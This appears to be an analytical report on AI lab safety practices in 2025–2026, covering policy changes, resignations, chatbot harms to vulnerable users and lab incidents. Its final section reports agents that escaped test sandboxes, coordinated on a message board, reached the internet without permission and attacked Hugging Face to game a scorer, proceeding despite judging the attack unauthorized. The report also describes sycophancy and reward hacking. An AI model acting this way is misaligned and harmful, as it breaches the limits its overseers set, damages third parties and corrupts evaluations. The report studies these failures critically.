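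Other labs have released models before publishing their safety test results. In 2023, Google told the White House that it would report on the abilities and limits of major new models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a report on it. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its safety report in August. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The delays don't prove that either company skipped the tests, but until the reports were published, users could not find out the models' risks.

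### Promises that depend on rivals

Labs have also revised the safety frameworks they use to decide when to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to relax its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, and that it would announce the decision publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other lab's.

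The following month, Anthropic narrowed its policy requiring stronger security for models that could help people make biological or similar weapons. Eight days before releasing its first model under this standard, it changed the definition so that the security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal the model. Anthropic disclosed the change in the policy's list of revisions. The new standard may have been sensible, since most thieves are not skilled employees. But narrowing a requirement just before it applies gives outsiders reason to wonder whether the lab could have met the old one.

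In February 2026, Anthropic made a much larger change by dropping a commitment in its original policy, published in September 2023, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Under the new policy, the company would delay a dangerous model only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued in the new policy's introduction that if careful developers stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace."

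Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had become less interested in regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the best-resourced states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. In place of the old promise, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap for its safety work.

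The argument against stopping alone is a serious one, and some numbers show what it depends on. Suppose Anthropic's next model has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a rival's has a 20 percent chance. If Anthropic stops and the rival builds its model first, the risk doubles. But the rival might stop too. If both then solved the problem together, the risk might fall to 2 percent. Let *q* be the chance that the rival follows. Stopping is safer when

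2*q* + 20(1 − *q*) < 10, or *q* > 0.56.

Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if its rivals are unlikely to follow its example. They sometimes do, at least in words, as when Altman endorsed Amodei's September 2026 call for the industry to slow down. The argument also requires Anthropic to be right that it is more careful than its rivals. Every lab can believe this about itself, and none will stop if they all do.

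The new policy closely resembles the outcome in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. The old promise was valuable because it was unconditional and might have held in a close race. But nobody outside Anthropic could ever enforce it. Since dropping it, the company has paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, in the summer of 2026, and later announced the six-week delay to its next model. The revision weakened a constraint on Anthropic, but it is not evidence that the company did less safety work.

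### Resignations in 2026

Staff who resign in public often disagree with their employers about different things. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. The same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. According to Tech Brew (2026), Hitzig feared that a growing financial incentive would lead the company to abandon these promises. Her objection concerned the ethics of how OpenAI would treat its users, and had little to do with how well it tested its models.

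Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Amodei responded with the essay calling for a slowdown, accepting part of the criticism. METR later found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing some of the work. This finding supports Coxon's worry about speed, but it does not show whether Anthropic's safety work had sped up as well.

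David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. On 3 October 2026 he published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care, and that its staff were too confident that they could solve problems as they came up.

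Robinson mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear. The approach has advantages, since millions of users will find faults that a few hundred testers miss. Steamboat crews learned in much the same way, but more than 2,000 people died in the meantime. Robinson thinks trial and error is no longer acceptable for AI, because a loss of control might be irreversible. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes his view that AI labs work with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear plants do. He wants the labs to hire safety experts from industries like nuclear power. He also wants new research into whether models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds significantly more capable ones.

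OpenAI answered that it was working with more outside evaluators and trying to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that the company also said it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. By then it had done both, which is hard to reconcile with a culture of pure haste. But it had paused after its agents had already caused trouble, so the pauses also fit Robinson's description of a company that fixes problems after they happen.

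Robinson argued that people needed to look deeper than specific rules, at culture. His charge is hard to check because nobody can look up whether a company was humble enough, as they might look up whether it ran a test. Some readers thought that people who quit AI companies for reasons of conscience should first disclose how much they had earned from their shares. That would be useful to know, though a former employee who still holds shares could lose money if his criticism hurts the company.

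### The three dismissals

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had been trying to preserve one of the few ways of seeing how a model reaches its decisions. Since late 2024, many leading models have written out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. A person or another program can read this text and may catch the model planning to cheat. A company could make a model more capable by letting it reason more internally, as numbers that nobody can read, but the company would lose this way of checking the model.

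The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives both sides of the dispute. In August 2026 Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people could not see. He said OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed the company's secrets before sharing it. On 1 September The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's newest model, and the company began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI dismissed the three about a week later.

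OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove her access to it nearly a year earlier. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

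Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, agreed that safety researchers should not be free to reveal technical secrets. But he thought the company needed to say what kind of information could justify such a drastic step, according to the Chinese outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, thought the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person.

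The stated reason may have been a pretext, but the public evidence does not establish that. Three people can break the same policy in different ways, and a company has legitimate reasons to protect the design of its models. It also has good reasons not to describe a leak publicly, but those reasons do not explain why it would not tell the researchers what they had done.

The effect on safety work is easier to judge than the motive. OpenAI lost three people who had worked on monitoring its models, and Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. That fear would matter even if the dismissals were justified, because people at Thiokol and Boeing knew of hazards that those who could have acted never heard about. OpenAI's research leaders, however, say they agree that the industry should keep models' reasoning readable. The company has also let staff from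 METR and Redwood assess its safety systems from the inside, although METR says OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion. Amodei used the occasion to promise that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* carries his full statement, in which he also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. The promise sounds stronger than the policy Anthropic adopted in February, because it does not depend on Anthropic having a lead, but it includes no test for when that confidence is justified.

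Anthropic's IPO gives its leaders more to lose from delaying a model. Each of its seven founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If postponing a model made the share price fall by 5 percent, each would lose more than $1 billion on paper. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its social mission against shareholders' profits. A separate trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but the founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to get their way in a dispute over whether a model was safe.

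Outsiders might also have trouble stopping Anthropic. Wiblin describes a draft federal law that the company had privately circulated. It would have let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a federal court in Washington that a catastrophe was imminent, and each order would have expired after 45 days. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company said it would rewrite the part that restricted state laws. Wiblin acknowledges that Anthropic had reason to fear giving wide powers to an administration that had been hostile to it.

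Five days after the listing, Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it, the danger Balesni and his colleagues had warned about. Multiple employees thought their executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

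Two dozen people are harder to dismiss than one or two, but readers cannot tell how many of them had seen the models themselves, or how many colleagues disagreed with them. They feared that executives would choose profit over safety in the future, but at the time both companies were still holding the models back. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since it also has to train and use its models safely, and said it might slow down even when this was costly.

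Anthropic announced its six-week delay on 30 November, less than two weeks after the listing. The delay costs money, so it is better evidence of the company's commitment to safety than the statement at the stock exchange. A harder test would be a safety problem that took Anthropic longer to fix than its rivals would need to catch up.

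## Chatbots and harm to users, 2025–2026

OpenAI tested the 2025 GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and most of the results looked good, so more testing time might not have prevented the mistake. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the results looked good despite the flattery.

### The flattering update

OpenAI refines its models using a reward that combines scores for qualities such as accuracy, safety and helpfulness. For this update, the company added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

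Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval counts for 20 percent of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 5.8. If approval counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6.5, and training makes the model more likely to flatter the next user. OpenAI thinks something similar happened because the new approval score and several other changes together weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

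OpenAI tested the update on subjects such as maths and coding. Its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could cause, though they included questions about suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, who liked it. But a model trained to win users' approval was likely to get it, so this trial could not show that approval was a poor goal.

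The people who approved the release knew that some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they went ahead because the trial users liked it. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that employees remember the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone finding the update too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, a messaging service, to discuss the problem.

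The update reached all users on 25 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, the chatbot congratulated them. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch if a model's behaviour worried testers, even when the figures looked good. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate possible answers, partly to make ChatGPT less flattering. A contractor can judge flattery with more detachment than the person receiving it, but users lose some privacy.

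Flattery was easy to measure, although the update's exact effect was hard to foresee. Anthropic had built a test for flattery in 2022, and OpenAI was still developing one. OpenAI therefore left out a practical check for a known hazard, probably because it gave too much weight to popularity. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that trial users of the new version were more likely to come back each day.

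The problem continued after OpenAI withdrew the update, because the company went back to a version from late March that Altman also considered too flattering. An even older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. OpenAI therefore kept a flawed model as ChatGPT's default until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. This is harder to excuse than the April release, because by then OpenAI knew about the fault. Many users wanted the old model, though, and protested when OpenAI tried to retire it. The company kept it available to paying customers until February 2026.

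### Deaths and lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical information about a method shortly before he died on 11 April. His parents sued OpenAI in August.

OpenAI released the April update two weeks after his death, so it cannot have contributed, but the flattering March version might have. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by the family's law firm, says the complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages without any meaningful intervention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet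 for signs of self-harm. If both accounts are right, OpenAI's software could detect his distress, but the company had not assigned anyone to respond to it.

OpenAI replied in court that Raine had broken its terms of service, that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death. But if the chatbot did discourage him from confiding in his family, it kept him from the people most likely to save him. The terms of service are a weak defence, since OpenAI could expect some unhappy teenagers to ignore them.

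In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology handled questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." After the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A test consisting of one question about suicide would miss this fault, which matters because a distressed user may send hundreds of messages.

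Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, faced similar lawsuits earlier. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of its characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging that the app had drawn him into a harmful relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

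In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the app had caused the deaths. Character.AI says it has invested "tremendous effort and resources in safety". In November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. This was an obvious remedy, but the company lost many of its most enthusiastic customers as a result.

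Other cases concern violence or delusions. The estate of an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes the lawsuit and a December 2025 letter in which 42 American attorneys general cited at least six deaths and told AI companies to test their chatbots more rigorously.

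### How many users are at risk

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. It also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent, or about 560,000 people. OpenAI said these estimates were uncertain and might change significantly.

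These people were in distress, but the figures do not show that ChatGPT caused it. Roughly 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users were typical, about 72,000 of them would die this way each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Some would have talked to it shortly before their deaths. Lawyers could therefore find many heartbreaking cases even if chatbots prevented more suicides than they caused.

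If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by even 1 percent, it would cause about 720 more deaths a year, and the increase would probably not be visible in national statistics. A 1 percent reduction would prevent the same number of deaths.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. However, participants chose how long to spend on it, so lonely people may have used it more.

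Doctors disagree less about the people who develop delusions. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* quotes a researcher, Chancellor, who thinks AI can trigger a decline but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. If so, a chatbot could be one cause of a breakdown in someone already vulnerable. The evidence is still new, and McGill University points out that many papers on the subject have not yet passed peer review.

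*AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by the British newspaper The Observer republished by the Pulitzer Center, found at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases alleging deaths or serious psychiatric harm linked to chatbots. It describes a man in the west of England whose doctors believe that long conversations with Grok led to his first psychotic episode. He already had post-traumatic stress disorder and a history of addiction.

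The article also reports an experiment by Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York. He gave five models a conversation in which a simulated user became steadily more delusional. Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions. When the user brought up suicide, Grok gave encouraging replies in four of five runs. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe, and became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing. The experiment shows that companies could build a model that handled long, disturbing conversations well, which had been in doubt. Because the user was simulated, it does not measure how many people the worse models hurt.

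Chatbots can also help people who are struggling. In a 2025 trial, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College gave a chatbot called Therabot to 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders, and put another 104 on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 percent among Therabot users with depression, a much larger improvement than in the waiting group. Heinz's team built Therabot for therapy, and staff monitored its conversations, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT.

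A 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, reflects more ordinary use. About 3 percent said the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These answers were self-reported and the survey had no comparison group, but they deserve the same attention as the stories of people who say a chatbot made them ill.

Many distressed users cannot easily get other help. PolitiFact reports that people find chatbots an attractive, affordable alternative to counselling. Ending every conversation about suicide might therefore also do harm. The better remedy is to make the model respond well and involve a person when the danger is serious. OpenAI has since introduced parental alerts and begun searching conversations for signs of self-harm. Psychiatrists at Stanford University tested GPT-5 with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. They found the model better than GPT-4o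 at detecting mental health problems, but still poor at identifying harmful patterns over a long conversation.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told OpenAI staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. This shows how a safety improvement could look like a commercial problem, but it does not prove that OpenAI removed a safeguard to reach the target.

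### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and an educator at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its software had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

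The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it. The company's rules allowed reviewers to refer a user to the police if there was an immediate risk of serious physical harm.

The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the police identified her. A journalist who reviewed some of her conversations reports that ChatGPT kept discussing firearms and mass shootings with her. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not respond to questions about the conversations.

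OpenAI had some reason to be cautious about calling the police. It said frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. False alarms would also be common. Suppose 80 of its 800 million weekly users are planning an attack, and its software flags all of them along with 8,000 people who are writing fiction or venting their anger. If OpenAI reported everyone it flagged, 99 percent of the police visits would be to people who were no danger. But in June 2025 the managers were considering one person, whose conversations had already alarmed some of their staff.

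After the shooting, OpenAI loosened its rule for reporting accounts and told the Canadian government that it would now report an account like the shooter's first one. It also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return. The quick change suggests that OpenAI could have loosened the rule earlier.

It is less certain that a call would have saved anyone. According to Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter's Plans?*, police had already seized guns from the shooter because of concerns about her mental health, and she had been in a psychiatric hospital. Officers might have visited, found no crime and left. American prosecutors allege that a person in Washington State gave her money and advice in the six months before the attack. The accused has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, she might have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. Still, a warning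 in June would have given the police months to look for new weapons.

The managers considered the danger and decided wrongly, which looks more like misjudgement than neglect. OpenAI's failure to notice the second account is closer to neglect because, although returning users are not easy to detect, anyone could have predicted that a banned user would try to come back.

In late October 2026, after the rule changed, Swedish radio reporters asked ChatGPT questions like those past attackers had asked. It still gave some harmful help, according to Dagens PS's *ChatGPT gav råd inför svensk skolattack*. OpenAI said the chatbot had repeatedly advised against harm, and that its latest safeguards were not yet active during the test.

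### Grok's sexualised images

The harm from Grok's image editor is much easier to trace than the harm from chatbot conversations, because the software itself made the images. In late December 2025 the social network X, which shares an owner with Grok, let users tell the chatbot to alter photographs other people had posted. Many asked it to undress women without their consent, and some targeted children.

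The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It examined a sample of 20,000 of 4.6 million images. The estimate for children is therefore based on about 100 images in the sample, and the true number could easily be a fifth higher or lower.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026. Within another week it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Grok's maker, xAI, could have added this block before release. It also had a warning, because in August 2025 a journalist found that Grok's video tool had produced nude footage of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. An earlier block would have prevented many of the images, although some users would have turned to other software.

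Many users misused the feature to humiliate the people in the photographs, and they share the blame with xAI, which neglected its defences. xAI's reasons for releasing the feature without defences are less clear. The Pulitzer Center article cites former employees who said that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, was "actively" trying to make Grok "more unhinged". It also cites a Washington Post investigation that found he wanted to revive Grok's popularity. xAI did not reply to the Observer's request for comment.

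### Lawsuits by nine states

Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that, by early September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over deaths and other harm to consumers. Thirty were new suits over Tumbler Ridge, so the total is a better measure of how many people are suing than of how many separate incidents occurred.

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026. Its attorney general had opened a criminal investigation in April into ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where a gunman killed two people and wounded six. The attorney general, citing the suspect's chat logs, said ChatGPT had given the suspect significant advice. OpenAI responded that the chatbot was "not responsible", according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting. OpenAI says bot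 "not responsible"* (2026).

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. They allege that the company misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. Several also object to how it marketed ChatGPT to children, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

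The states want damages, penalties and changes to ChatGPT. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) notes that they also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. That demand has little to do with teenagers' conversations, and a judge may well treat it separately. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman said no system was perfect but that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them. The states have yet to prove their claims in court.

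States suing OpenAI under consumer protection law may have an easier task than the families do. A family suing over a death generally has to prove that ChatGPT helped to cause it, while a state can concentrate on whether OpenAI misled customers. OpenAI's admission that its safeguards weaken in long conversations could help a state's case if the company had promised customers stronger protection. A victory would show that OpenAI had misled people about the risk, but it would not settle whether ChatGPT had helped to cause any deaths.

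Because a state can seek penalties on behalf of thousands of people at once, the states' lawsuits could also give OpenAI a financial reason to prevent harms too small for one person to sue over, such as a month of bad advice or a friendship lost because of a chatbot.

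## AI agents that left their test environments, 2026

In July 2026, during a test of OpenAI's models, hundreds of agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which stores AI models and data for other developers. More than six weeks earlier, OpenAI employees had noticed agents getting out of their test environments.

### The warnings before Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment that should have had no internet access, and left out some of the safeguards it builds into its products. Leaving them out was reasonable, because if a model refuses to attack anything, testers learn little about what criminals could do with it if they got round its safeguards.

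On 26 August the company published its own *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which supplies these dates:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Did not put a stop to it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test | Let the test continue |
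| 4–5 July | An internal service crashed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Shut the service down and fixed the weaknesses it knew about |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again, a day after the tests restarted | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it | Asked whether its own data was safe |
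| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to the agents | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The agents were supposed to work separately, but some left notes on a shared internal service asking for files or help, and others replied. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June knew about this message board. The alert may not have seemed urgent because a hacking test produces activity that looks like an attack.

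The leaders who dealt with the crash eight days later did not know the message board existed or why it mattered. They fixed the weaknesses they could see and restarted the tests. Their repairs erased the board, but agents soon built another.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Agents also broke into OpenAI's network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face had contained the attack by itself and reported it to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies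 say*.

The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and identified 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Their most surprising finding, described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, was that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to find the answers to the test. They had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, and they wanted to trick the scorer into accepting those answers as legitimate.

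The attack could not have helped the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found an answer. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. One hesitated, then continued when another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

Impossible tasks made the problem worse, because an agent that had no permitted way to succeed and tended not to give up had more reason to look for a forbidden one. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. Yet 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

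OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the evidence of what the company knew in May and June comes mostly from OpenAI itself. Its account of the warnings it missed is probably accurate, because a company has little reason to invent them, but outsiders cannot tell whether there were others.

### Monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Before July, the company used it to monitor many of the training runs for its most advanced models and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says that if its current system had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

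That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the software after the attack using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour. The version available in early July might have caught less. But even a weaker monitor would probably have found something, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and went ahead.

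OpenAI could have measured its models' full hacking ability while monitoring them. The usual argument for leaving safeguards out of a test is that they can hide what a model is capable of. An instruction to stay within bounds can do this because it changes how the model behaves, but a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts a person changes much less.

### Putting the four questions to OpenAI

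OpenAI knew about the hazard. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May, and had traced the June alert to agents working together. They had not seen agents attack another company, but a hacking test is plainly dangerous to other people if its agents can get online.

OpenAI later discovered a further cause when it reviewed its records. During training, some agents had exploited flaws in their environment to complete tasks and had received rewards for it, which encouraged further exploits. OpenAI could have known about this risk, at least in general terms, because researchers have understood for about a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to earn rewards, and OpenAI itself has published work on the problem.

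A remedy was also affordable. The monitoring software existed, and using it on more tests would mostly have required extra computing power and someone to answer the alerts. If it had raised ten false alarms a month and each had stopped a test for an hour, the delays would have taken nearly three years to add up to two weeks, which is how long OpenAI later paused some of its most important training.

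OpenAI's reason for leaving the monitoring out is less clear. The company says it had concentrated on coding agents instead of research tests, which does not fully explain the gap. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* adds that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. That looks hasty, but the people who decided this may have believed they had solved the problem. None of this shows that a manager rejected the monitoring to save money or meet a deadline.

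Stopping the test on 27 June might not have been enough to prevent the harm. OpenAI interrupted the agents on 5 July, but they were back on the internet the day after the tests resumed, because the company had repaired particular weaknesses without understanding what the agents were doing. Monitoring would have given it that understanding. But an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff had already let one test continue after an alert. With monitoring and a firm rule about when to stop, OpenAI would very probably have prevented the attack.

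The Hugging Face case therefore counts as neglect, although the evidence that production pressure was the reason is weak.

### The tests run by Irregular

Incidents at other labs provide more direct evidence of pressure. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google caused trouble outside their test environments during tests run by Irregular, a company that examines AI systems for security risks. Irregular's chief executive blamed human error and time pressure.

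On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. The earliest breach happened in April, about three months before the public learned of it.

These incidents differ from OpenAI's, in which the agents had to defeat the controls around them, partly by finding weaknesses that nobody knew about. When a test is misconfigured, the controls are not properly in place to begin with. If the mistake was that a computer meant to be isolated could reach the internet, a tester could have found it in minutes by trying to open an outside web page from that computer before the test began.

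The chief executive's explanation deserves some weight because it reflects badly on his own company. However, "human error" and "time pressure" are not really separate causes, since people make more mistakes when they hurry. A safe test should also not depend on nobody making a mistake. The labs share the responsibility, because they hired Irregular to test models they knew might be able to hack, and could have checked the set-up themselves. Several labs also rely on one contractor, so its rushed work can endanger all of them at once.

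### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI first shut down the models involved. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack, which it had never planned to release, and of other models derived from it. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it did plan to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

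OpenAI also now requires monitoring of the chain of thought whenever it trains or tests a model with tools that is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that played a smaller part in the attack. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff had let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule requires evidence that it is safe to continue, a burden of proof that NASA's managers had reversed before the *Challenger* launch.

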